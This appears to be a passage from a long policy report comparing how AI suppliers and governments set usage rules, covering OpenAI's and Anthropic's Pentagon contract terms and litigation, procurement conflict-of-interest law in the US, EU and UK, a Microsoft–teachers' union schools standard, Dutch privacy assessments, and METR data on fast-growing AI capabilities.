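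Anthropic's exclusions would have applied whatever the law or the Pentagon's policy required. OpenAI's limit on weapons depends entirely on what another rule requires, so a reader has to look up that rule to find out what the limit forbids.

| Limit | Does it depend on another rule? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: lethal autonomous warfare | No |
| Anthropic: mass surveillance of Americans | No |
| OpenAI: autonomous weapons | Yes, it applies only where law, regulation or policy requires human control |
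| OpenAI: other high-stakes decisions | Yes, it applies only where the same authorities require human approval |
| OpenAI: monitoring Americans' private information (first text) | Yes, it bars "unconstrained monitoring" as consistent with existing law |
| OpenAI: domestic surveillance (added in March) | Partly, since it bars intentional surveillance "consistent with applicable laws" but names purchased data |
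| OpenAI: domestic law enforcement | Yes, it allows whatever the law permits |

Amodei had pointed out on CBS that the government could legally buy commercial data about Americans and analyse it with AI, as The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* reports. The first version of OpenAI's contract would probably have allowed this. The March amendment addresses his objection almost exactly by prohibiting deliberate tracking of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". It came within days of OpenAI publishing the first text, so criticism very likely prompted it.

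The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave a gap. If an analyst searches for foreigners and the system also gathers records on thousands of Americans, the Pentagon could argue that nobody meant to monitor them. Amodei had warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. OpenAI also says the Pentagon "affirmed" that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The contract language OpenAI quotes does not include that promise.

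### If the Pentagon rewrites its policy

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023. Suppose that next year the Pentagon replaces it with a directive that lets an armed drone choose and attack targets without anyone's approval, and that no statute forbids this. An officer then asks to connect OpenAI's model to the drone.

On a plain reading the contract would allow it. The limit applies where policy "requires" human control, and the new policy no longer would.

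OpenAI disagrees, saying that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so its system would still have to meet the 2023 standard. The quoted text gives this some support because it cites the directive by date, which usually fixes the version. But that citation appears in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment, while the sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", without a date. Another clause may settle which version applies, and OpenAI could end the doubt by publishing it.

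Even if OpenAI is right about the date, critics have a more basic objection to the policy itself. The Decoder points out that the 2023 directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, not a person's approval of each attack. A commander could argue that she exercised such judgment when she chose the area and hours in which the drone would search for targets. If that argument holds, the contract might permit the drone today, and freezing the policy would only preserve a weak standard.

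Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied that people cannot distrust the government's reading of laws and contracts and also believe that Anthropic's contractual restrictions would have held. She is right about a government that is willing to ignore its contracts, since no wording would stop it. But most disputes are about what a term covers, and "no lethal autonomous warfare" leaves less to argue about than a reference to someone else's policy. Parties could still dispute that phrase, because people do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is, as Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

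A limit that depends on other rules can also tighten when those rules do. If Congress required human approval for some class of attack, OpenAI's clause would cover it without a new negotiation. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported in July on one attempt to legislate. Pressure to loosen the rules seems at least as likely. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command this autumn, and a memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

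### Enforcement through the product

Anthropic could not enforce its exclusions through Claude Gov. After delivering the finished model, the company could not view the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model, or shut it down. A monitoring tool scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company would have learned of it only if somebody told it.

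OpenAI keeps its model on cloud servers instead of installing it on military equipment. Requests pass through a "safety stack" that includes classifiers, programs that sort text as permitted or forbidden. OpenAI runs them and can update them at any time. Engineers with security clearances help government users, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI argues that these arrangements let it check for itself whether anyone crosses its red lines, and that its contract therefore protects those lines better than Anthropic's did.

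Cloud-only deployment and classifiers enforce limits more strongly than a promise, but they have weaknesses. OpenAI is confident that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on board, which the contract doesn't provide. The Decoder replies that a drone could receive targeting decisions from a server over a data link. Keeping the model in the cloud rules out its use in weapons that must work without a connection, but it doesn't ensure that a person controls the others. Classifiers also process only the request, not the situation around it. A request to rank the vehicles in an aerial photograph by military value could come from an analyst writing a report or from software that fires at the top-ranked vehicle.

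The quoted terms also don't settle what happens when a filter blocks a lawful use. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, but the Pentagon is allowed to use the system for all lawful purposes, so each side could claim that the other had broken the agreement.

The arrangement gives the public a second organisation that might notice misuse and stop it. But none of the language OpenAI has published requires either party to report a breach to Congress, a court or anyone else, whereas Microsoft's schools standard and Utah's agreements both include reporting duties. The remedy OpenAI mentions is to terminate the contract. Its cleared staff could face prosecution if they disclosed classified details, so outsiders might learn that a contract had ended without learning why. OpenAI would also lose revenue by leaving, and after February it has to consider what the Pentagon did to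 the last supplier that refused a demand, so it has strong reasons to settle a breach quietly.

OpenAI also says the Pentagon plans a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff to discuss new capabilities and privacy. The group could become a permanent forum where the government and its suppliers write usage rules together. Its announced members include no legislators or civil liberties groups, so it would lack the third party that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted in such talks.

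The Pentagon allowed OpenAI a kind of control that it accused Anthropic of having. In his memorandum supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic had no technical means to do this, whereas OpenAI can update its filters while the system is in use. This suggests that the Pentagon's main objection was not to a supplier's technical power over the product, although it may also just trust OpenAI more.

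### Who should decide

The Pentagon bases its case on democratic accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and courts can review those laws, but an AI company's executives are unelected. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Even if one company used a veto wisely, it shouldn't have one, because the next company might use it foolishly or favour one party's wars over the other's.

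Michael testified that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to an exclusion. Such a call would be no use during a missile attack. Separately, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad, which media reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection, but officers planning a raid can't wait to find that out. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical AI creates such uncertainty whenever it keeps control over lawful uses. The problem would multiply with several suppliers, each with its own exclusions.

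Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's proposed limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the military conducts operations. A manufacturer that thinks its product will kill the wrong people has good reason not to sell it for killing. The refusal also did not stop the military from doing anything lawful. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, so "lawful" was too weak a test.

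Anthropic has a much better claim to expertise on the first exclusion than on the second. The first depends on whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, a fact about Anthropic's own product that the Pentagon could test. If the Pentagon found Claude reliable enough, Anthropic's argument for the exclusion would fail. The second depends on how much the government should be able to learn about its citizens. That is a political question on which an AI company has no special authority, although it may still decline to take part.

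Anthropic's advice also deserves less suspicion than a supplier's usually does, because Anthropic was asking for limits that would cost it sales. The Decoder reports that the Claude app rose to first place in the App Store as users rallied behind the company, but risking the whole federal market for that gain would be a strange commercial strategy.

The two sides' claims are usually compatible. The government decides which military uses are lawful, the supplier decides what to sell, and the government buys elsewhere if it has to. The claims conflict when no other supplier is good enough, because a refusal then limits what an elected government can do. They also conflict when the government punishes a refusal instead of buying elsewhere, which was the issue in court.

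### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. One statute, from 2010, allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under that statute. The court read the statute as aimed at covert acts such as hacking, and found no basis for suspecting that a company arguing openly over contract terms would sabotage its own model. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

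The judge also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond in advance. Agencies weakened the government's case by continuing to discuss and, according to news reports, deploy Anthropic's newer Mythos model after the designation. The risk assessment weakened it further. Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael had done it while negotiating the contract with Anthropic, which gave him conflicting roles. The court nonetheless stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

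The second statute, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this statute by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. The Pentagon tests each new version before use, which should reduce that risk, though perhaps not eliminate it.

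In its free speech analysis, which Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length, the majority relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon had kept awarding it work and acted only after the company rejected a contract term. The two courts drew opposite conclusions about motive from largely the same events. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also thought balancing the risks of new technology was a job for the president and the secretary.

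Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate", which the 2018 law lists alongside words such as "sabotage", as covering only deliberate subversion and deception. She did not think Congress meant it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

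Her warning matters for any negotiation over usage rules. A supplier that risks only one contract by refusing a term has some bargaining power. It has much less if it could also lose the business of every contractor that uses its product in Pentagon systems. The majority's reasoning could apply to OpenAI, which also trains each new version of its models and controls the filters.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier adds that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to a narrower threat (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when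 Morse predicted that it would agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse bases this prediction on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive. The designation under the 2018 law stands until the court acts.

### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

Much less is public about what other AI companies accepted. Hegseth's January order covers every Pentagon contract for AI services, and in February he told Anthropic that other suppliers had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. If Google and xAI have signed contracts since the order, they have presumably agreed to some form of "any lawful use", but neither seems to have published its contract language. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every company the terms it had accepted. Without seeing the other contracts,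 outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon did so, or whether any other supplier controls its own filters.

Despite their employers' military contracts, some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. OpenAI itself told the government that it opposed the designation.

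The Decoder argues that OpenAI and Google should have joined Anthropic in setting the same limits, because a joint refusal would have left the Pentagon with far fewer options. That is probably true, but it would also have made the Pentagon's complaint more serious. The military can buy from another company when one refuses, but if all the leading companies refuse the same use, they have in effect made a rule for the armed forces without Congress having any say.

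## Conflict-of-interest safeguards and where they stop

Governments dealt with suppliers writing their own rules long before AI. A company that helps an army specify a radio, and then sells the army radios, can write the requirements to fit its own product. Purchasing law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom tries to prevent this, but it applies mainly when a public body buys something. Suppliers often help with usage rules months or years before a purchase.

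### The American rule on specifications

US purchasing law calls this problem an organisational conflict of interest. The official definition, which *Identifying and Mitigating Organizational Conflicts of Interest* quotes, covers a company that may be unable to give the government impartial advice because of its other activities or relationships. It also covers a company whose objectivity in the contract work might suffer, or one with an unfair competitive advantage.

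The rule that applies most closely to co-writing is the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.505-2 Preparing specifications or work statements* (2026). If a company writes complete specifications for an existing product, and an agency uses them in a competitive purchase, the company is barred from supplying that product for a reasonable period, which must last at least as long as the first production contract. The rule is stricter about work statements, which describe the system or services an agency wants. A company can lose its right to supply the system even if it only assisted with the statement, or only provided material leading "directly, predictably, and without delay" to it.

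The ban on work statements has three exceptions. A company may still supply the system if it is the only source, if it helped develop and design the system, or if more than one contractor helped prepare the statement. Despite the ban on specifications, a company may describe its own product when the government asks, and industry representatives may help refine specifications if officials supervise and control the work.

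The regulation makes an exception for developers on the grounds that their advantage is unavoidable and therefore not unfair. Agencies normally hire the firms that have done the most advanced work, and those firms will naturally design around what they already know. They can also start production sooner than anyone else. This reasoning fits a general-purpose chatbot less well than a new aircraft engine that the government has paid a company to design, because the chatbot's supplier has already built the product and sells it to everyone.

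The exception for a sole source makes sense if the aim is to protect competition, since there is none to protect. It fits usage rules less well, because an agency that has trained its staff on one chatbot and decides that no other will do may let that chatbot's supplier draft the work statement when the agency depends on the supplier most.

The head of an agency or a senior delegate can also waive the rule in writing when applying it would not serve the government's interest, according to Schwabe's *Part 9—Contractor Qualifications* (2025), a law firm's marked-up copy of the regulation. The contracting officer must award the contract to the apparent winner unless there is a conflict that cannot be avoided or mitigated.

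The rewrite of the whole acquisition regulation, which began in 2025, has changed these rules little. Schwabe's copy of this part shows few changes beyond "must" replacing "shall", and the law firm Wiley's *Decoding the FAR Overhaul* lists the conflict rules among those that regulators changed least. Nearly all federal agencies adopted the interim texts. On 18 September 2026 the regulators formally proposed a new version of Part 9, which contains the conflict rules, and gave the public until 19 October to comment, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

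A more ambitious reform has stalled. In late 2022 Congress passed an act to modernise the conflict rules, after an outcry over a consultancy that had advised drug companies and their federal regulator at the same time (Haynes Boone, *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse*). The act set a deadline of June 2024, but regulators did not publish a proposal until January 2025. It would move the rules to a new subpart on organisational conflicts (Federal Register, 2025). Regulators had already withdrawn a 2011 attempt because it was too old. In July 2026 four senators from both parties complained that the rule was still unfinished and asked for a timetable (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026).

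The acquisition regulation applies only to federal agencies. When a school district spends federal grant money, a separate rule requires it to exclude any contractor that drafted the specifications or requirements from competing for that purchase. This rule has no exception for developers or for a sole source, but like the regulation, it applies only when there is a purchase.

### Advisory committees

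The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 can apply to guidance even when the agency is not planning a purchase. It covers groups with outside members that an agency sets up or uses to get collective advice. The agency must file a charter, balance the members' viewpoints, announce meetings and normally open them to the public, and release the committee's papers. Most committees end after two years unless the agency renews them.

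An agency can easily stay outside the act. One company is not a committee, so an official can work on a draft with a supplier for months without triggering the act. She can also meet five suppliers together if she asks for their individual opinions rather than a joint recommendation. The Supreme Court narrowed the act further in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989). The Justice Department had regularly asked a committee of the American Bar Association to assess possible judges, and the court held that this was not "using" the committee under the act.

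The act also doesn't keep interested companies off a committee. Agencies often appoint a company's employee to represent the industry. The federal conflict-of-interest laws for officials don't apply to representatives, since everyone expects them to speak for an interest. The act is useful mainly because it opens meetings and papers to the public, so outsiders can see what the company asked for. The Pentagon's planned working group with AI companies could fall under the act if the group makes joint recommendations, but the Pentagon could close meetings that deal with classified matters.

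### European and British law

European law, by contrast, does not let governments automatically bar a company from bidding for a public contract it helped prepare. Belgium used to bar any company that had done research or preparatory studies for the contract. Fabricom, a Belgian contractor, challenged the ban, and in 2005 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Belgium. The court accepted that such a company may know more than its rivals and may steer the terms in its own favour, even without meaning to. But it held that the company must have a chance to show that its involvement did not distort competition in the particular case.

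Two articles of the EU's 2014 procurement directive cover suppliers that advise a public body before a tender. Article 40 lets the body consult suppliers and use their advice, provided this doesn't distort competition or breach the principles of equal treatment and transparency. Under Article 41, if an adviser later bids, the body must give the other bidders the relevant information it exchanged with the adviser and enough time to prepare. It may exclude the adviser only if nothing else would ensure equal treatment, and must first give the adviser a chance to respond.

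The European Commission's work programme for 2026 includes a new procurement act. The two articles continue to apply until a replacement takes effect.

Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, keeps much of this approach and adds a disclosure requirement. A public body may talk to suppliers while preparing a purchase, but it must take steps to prevent an unfair advantage. It must also publish a notice about these talks or explain in the tender notice why it did not. If a supplier has gained an unfair advantage that the body cannot avoid, the body must treat that supplier as excluded.

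The act also requires the body to prepare a conflicts assessment before the tender opens and keep it up to date. The assessment must record the conflicts the body has found, what it has done about them, and any circumstances that could lead a reasonable person to wrongly believe that a conflict exists. The body must confirm publicly that it has prepared the assessment but does not have to publish it, so outsiders do not learn what officials concluded.

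### One supplier under all three laws

Suppose a supplier gives 200 schools free licences for its chatbot for a year. Halfway through, its staff help the education department write national guidance on chatbots in class. The guidance recommends that chatbots send teachers a weekly summary of each pupil's use, which only this supplier's product does. Ten months later the department opens a competition for a national contract, and the supplier bids. The US federal government doesn't buy software for ordinary American schools, so in a US version of this example the buyer would be the Defense Department, which runs schools for military families.

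| Step | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free licences | No purchasing conflict rule yet, but the agency needs authority to accept a gift | Outside procurement law unless the supplier gets something of value in return | Broadly the same test as in the EU |
| Writing the guidance | Advisory-committee law, if officials ask a group for collective advice | No purchasing duty yet | No purchasing duty unless officials are already preparing a purchase |
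| Preparing the competition | Contracting officer must look for conflicts and plan how to deal with them | Department must correct any advantage from earlier advice | Engagement notice and conflicts assessment |
| The supplier's bid | Barred if its text led directly to the work statement, subject to exceptions and waiver | Barred only as a last resort, after a hearing | Barred if the department cannot avoid the unfair advantage |

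Free licences can fall under European procurement law. In 2020 the Court of Justice considered a deal in which Berlin gave Cologne its fire-service software at no charge and each city agreed to share later improvements. The court held that such a deal could be a public contract because the promised improvements had value. The same might be true when a supplier receives usage data or publicity in return for free licences, though much would depend on what the parties had agreed.

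The guidance is the harder case. If the tender said only that products must comply with the national guidance, the weekly summary would become a requirement even though no purchasing official wrote it.

In the United States, the ban would probably not apply to the supplier. The supplier wrote guidance for schools, not a work statement, and the competition came ten months later, so it is hard to describe the guidance as leading to the work statement directly and without delay. The ban would be much more likely to apply if the department had copied the guidance into its work statement within a few weeks.

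European law gives the supplier less room. Article 41 covers a bidder that has advised the public body "whether in the context of Article 40 or not", so it doesn't matter that nobody called the talks a market consultation. The supplier could still argue that the guidance had nothing to do with preparing the purchase, but that argument looks weak once the tender relies on the guidance. A rival could also object to the weekly summary itself, since European law restricts specifications that favour one product without good reason.

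The British position is somewhere between the two. The duties on market engagement cover talks to prepare a purchase, and the supplier can argue that there was no purchase to prepare. The conflict-of-interest duty may apply more broadly because, under the act, anyone who influences a purchasing decision counts as taking part in it. It is unclear whether that includes someone who influenced the guidance ten months earlier.

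A department could close much of this gap itself by announcing at the start that anyone who helps draft the guidance will count as involved in every later purchase that relies on it. The supplier would then know the consequences of helping with the draft, and might comment in public instead.

Even when purchasing law applies, it affects only the bid. If the department excluded the supplier, schools would still be reading a recommendation that fits the supplier's product. The law also exists largely to protect competitors, so it works much better against favouritism than against leniency. If a rule favours one company, the others have a reason to object, and one of them may sue. But if the guidance is too relaxed about how often teachers should check a chatbot's answers, every supplier gains and none has a reason to complain. The pupils and parents who lose by it usually have no right to challenge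 a tender.

### The teachers' union agreement with Microsoft

An organisation of users drafted the schools standard of September 2026, in an attempt to avoid a conflict of interest. The parties to the standard are Microsoft and the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training body that the American Federation of Teachers created in 2025. Weingarten, the union's president, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, signed it on 7 September.

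The National Academy for AI Instruction sets out ten principles. They include duties that go beyond existing privacy practice, though these duties have limits.

| Subject | What Microsoft must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI models | Not use data from students or teachers, even with names removed | May use it for safety tools; may use de-identified technical data to improve products, but not to train generative models |
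| Decisions about people | Allow for human review | The product must permit a review; nobody has to carry one out |
| Actions on a student's behalf | Keep features that act outside Microsoft's own systems off by default | A school administrator can turn them on |
| Changing supplier | Let schools export their data free and put no barriers in their way | Deletion may take up to 180 days |
| Independent certificates | Hold or pursue several, including one for managing AI | Microsoft expects the AI certificate by the end of 2027 |
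| Research | Pay for an independent study of how AI products perform for different groups of students | Only the academy and the union can enforce this |

The standard applies to products designed and marketed mainly for education. It excludes general-purpose tools for office work, search and communication, even when schools use them. It may therefore not apply when a pupil writes an essay with an AI feature in an ordinary word processor. This exclusion will matter more as suppliers add AI to more of their products.

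The permission to use technical data for product improvement has also drawn criticism. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, points to research showing that AI models can often identify people in anonymised data by combining small details. The standard partly addresses this objection by covering only data that nobody could reasonably link to an individual. But somebody still has to judge whether such a link is reasonably possible, and the company holds the data needed to check.

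The rules for teachers are the weakest part because the standard explicitly places no obligation on school districts. The academy promises to teach that educators may not use AI to grade without human review, to decide on discipline or placement, to assess anyone's psychological state, or to watch people to predict their behaviour. But if a teacher let a chatbot grade essays without reading them, the teacher would be ignoring the academy's training, and neither the teacher nor the district would be breaking the agreement.

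To make the privacy duties enforceable, a district asks Microsoft for the protections, and Microsoft writes them into the district's licence, data agreement or an addendum. The wording may differ from the standard as long as it protects at least as much. The district can then cancel over a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, or seek damages, as far as its contract and the law allow. Microsoft had 90 days from the signing, until 6 December 2026, to make this possible.

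Microsoft has promised to cover every district from 1 November, and according to Gioino, Smith said that districts don't need to do anything. Microsoft may well have chosen to do more than it agreed to, but the signed text refers to districts that request the protections or opt in. A district that wants to be sure of its rights should therefore ask for them in writing.

The academy can enforce the standard as well, though slowly. It has to give Microsoft a reasonable time to fix a breach, and may not remove the company from the standard just because a repair is unfinished. Disputes go first to senior staff on both sides. Before naming Microsoft in a public statement about removal, the academy must usually give it five business days to comment. The academy can still go to court immediately to stop serious continuing harm. Microsoft can leave on 60 days' notice, but it may never train on the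 data it has already collected.

The academy's name is on the cover, but it is not clear who wrote all of the text. A passage in one addendum refers to "our customers" and is evidently Microsoft's own. Another addendum exempts two Microsoft products that coach students in public speaking from the list of forbidden data practices, which is probably sensible, since such a tool has to analyse a student's voice. A checklist at the end includes a step for the academy to confirm the process for "required 30-day notices" of new features, although the principles require notice without specifying a period. The most likely explanation is that an earlier draft promised 30 days and the checklist was not updated. Without the drafts, outsiders can't tell who asked for any such change, or why.

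The academy also depends on the companies whose conduct it is supposed to judge. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up with the union through a five-year, $23 million partnership, according to Sparks, and Microsoft pledged $12.5 million of that. Microsoft has also agreed to defend the academy and the union if a district or user sues them over its products, and to pay any damages. That protects teachers' dues, but it gives the academy another reason to avoid a dispute with Microsoft. The funding makes the academy a doubtful choice as the main enforcer of the terms, though it doesn't make the terms themselves bad. Districts, which receive no such money, are better placed to enforce the terms, provided they put them in their contracts.

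The other two funders had not signed by 10 September. Anthropic said it was working with the union on the standard, and Weingarten hoped both companies would join. If they do, comparing their addenda with Microsoft's would show what each company negotiated.

### The Dutch assessments

The Dutch government and universities hired outside assessors to examine Microsoft's products, published the risks the assessors found, and only then negotiated with the company. The assessors count as fully independent evaluators because the buyers chose and paid them.

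The first case concerned Microsoft Office rather than generative AI. In 2018 the Dutch justice ministry, which negotiated with Microsoft for the whole central government and its roughly 300,000 workstations, commissioned a data protection impact assessment of Office. European law requires such an assessment when processing personal data is likely to put people at high risk. The assessors, a consultancy called Privacy Company, studied the data that Office sent back to Microsoft about how it was used. They found that Microsoft was collecting data on up to 25,000 types of event, sometimes including the subject line of an email or a sentence that someone had run through the spelling checker. Users could not see this data or turn off its collection. The published assessment listed eight high risks.

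Microsoft agreed to change the software and accepted new contract terms in 2019. When the assessors retested the product, they found that the changes had dealt with the high risks in the installed version of Office, but not in the online version or the mobile apps, and the ministry advised officials to avoid those for the time being. Later that year Microsoft offered similar terms to business and public customers worldwide.

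SURF, the cooperative that buys technology for Dutch universities, took the same approach to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Office. Its December 2024 assessment found four high risks, including that Microsoft did not make clear what personal data it kept about people's use of Copilot, and that Copilot could produce false statements about people, which users might believe. SURF advised universities not to use Copilot. Microsoft then made changes, and in September 2025 SURF lowered its rating to two medium risks. It still told universities to be cautious and to decide for themselves which uses to permit.

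In terms of the advice models, the Dutch buyers replaced the supplier's unverifiable claims with their own evidence before they began to bargain. They could name a fault, ask for a particular repair and test whether it worked. The public warning also helped, because Microsoft stood to lose sales until it fixed the product. The Microsoft agreement in the United States reverses this order. The parties settled the terms in September, and the independent study is due within the following twelve months.

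This method has drawbacks. Microsoft had been selling Copilot to businesses for about a year before the first assessment appeared, and Dutch universities spent much of the next year under advice not to use it, losing whatever benefit it might have brought. A small country could also struggle to repeat the exercise for every new AI product. And a data protection assessment covers what happens to people's information, not whether students who use Copilot learn less or whether lecturers should allow it in exams. The Dutch universities largely had to answer questions like those themselves.

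The assessors succeeded partly because central government was a large customer and because the EU's data protection law, with its heavy fines, had come into force only months before the first report. A single school with the same findings would have had much less success.

### What each safeguard fixes and what it costs

Publishing drafts marked to show who proposed what makes it easier to trace a clause to the company that gains from it. Such drafts would have quickly settled the question of the missing 30 days. Publishing them requires little more than officials' time, though suppliers may speak less frankly if everyone will read their suggestions. A marked draft lets a rival, a teacher or a journalist examine the clause itself, whereas disclosing a conflict of interest leaves readers to guess how far to discount the advice.

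American law already makes some of this possible. Agencies can normally withhold internal drafts from people who request them. But the Supreme Court held in 2001, in a dispute over water rights in Oregon, that this protection does not cover advice from outsiders pursuing their own interests at the expense of others. A supplier's suggested wording for guidance is often advice of this kind, although the agency may still black out trade secrets.

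Users with a seat at the table can raise questions that suppliers have no reason to raise. The main drawbacks are slower talks and the expense of hiring someone to study the test results for them. The union academy shows how awkward it is for suppliers to provide that money. A government that wants to include a teachers' or patients' group would do better to pay for the group's experts itself. It should also consider who is missing, since no parent or pupil signed the schools standard.

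Involving several suppliers reduces the risk of rules that fit only one product, and US purchasing law lifts its ban on supplier-written work statements when more than one supplier takes part. That exception is too generous for usage rules, because competitors will catch a requirement for one company's weekly summary but not a rule that is too lenient on all of them. Officials can rely on suppliers for advice about features but should look elsewhere for advice on how much to use the product. Meetings between rivals also need some care under competition law.

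Independent evaluators address the official's lack of knowledge, but they are the most expensive item on the list. The cost recurs because a new version of a model can make last year's tests worthless. The supplier can pay for the evaluators if it has no other role. The schools standard, as written, handles this well. Microsoft pays for the study of different student groups but may not choose the researchers, direct them, or delay publication. Utah's state-approved evaluators could work under the same terms.

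Expiry dates help prevent rules from staying in force after the evidence behind them is out of date. The schools standard lasts two years unless both sides renew it in writing, although its general terms make this unclear by referring to the length of the service agreement. Someone has to redo the work each time the rules expire, and by then the supplier may have more bargaining power. Expiry dates are most useful when renewal requires new test results, because otherwise busy officials will probably sign the old text again.

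A ban on promotional use targets the benefit a supplier gets just from being seen with the government. A long-standing GSA contract clause forbids companies to advertise in a way that implies federal endorsement. The public loses very little from such a ban, though some companies may give less free help in return. The ban also protects officials, who find it harder to criticise a product after appearing in its advertising. The schools standard, by contrast, is presented as a "seal of excellence". This has some merit, because a company with a seal has something to lose if it breaks the rules. But the company gets the seal when it signs, and it would be safer to award it after the independent study has reported.

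Limits on moving between jobs are meant to stop officials from favoring a supplier they hope to work for, and to stop a supplier's former employees from favoring it once they work for the government. US law bars former officials from ever lobbying the government over a specific contract or case they personally worked on, and those who handled contracts worth more than $10 million may have to wait a year before taking the contractor's pay. But general guidance usually doesn't count as a specific case, which leaves a gap for officials who co-write rules with a supplier. An official below the senior ranks could write rules for classroom chatbots, join a chatbot company, and ask her former colleagues to relax the rules, all within months.

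A long ban on officials going to work for the supplier would close that gap, but it would also make hiring harder. Governments already struggle to recruit people who understand AI, and few will come if they cannot return to industry. A narrower limit would keep most of the benefit. For a year or two after leaving government, an official could work for the supplier but not contact their old department about rules they had helped to write. Someone joining government from a supplier would stay out of talks with that company for the same period.

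## Oversight as AI systems become more capable

AI usage rules can become outdated even when conflict-of-interest rules determine who drafts them. A Utah agreement runs for up to 12 months before anyone has to renew it, and the schools standard runs for two years. A supplier's models can change a great deal in that time.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the change by measuring their time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, such as 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March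 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the doubling continues, it will grow about tenfold during a 12-month agreement and a hundredfold during the two years of the schools standard.

These figures don't apply directly to a clinic or a classroom. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A tenfold longer horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't make a model ten times better at judging whether an old prescription still suits a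 patient, but it does make the product likely to be doing different work by the end of the agreement.

### Rules that outlast the model

Doctronic and the state of Utah finished signing their agreement on 24 October 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists five leading models that METR had newly measured by early 2026, all released after the agreement was signed.

| Release | Date | Days after signing |
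|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 24 November 2025 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5 February 2026 | 104 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 104 |

Three companies released five models in the agreement's first four months, and the 12-month total is higher. A company that builds a health or classroom product on someone else's model may have to switch models when that one is withdrawn.

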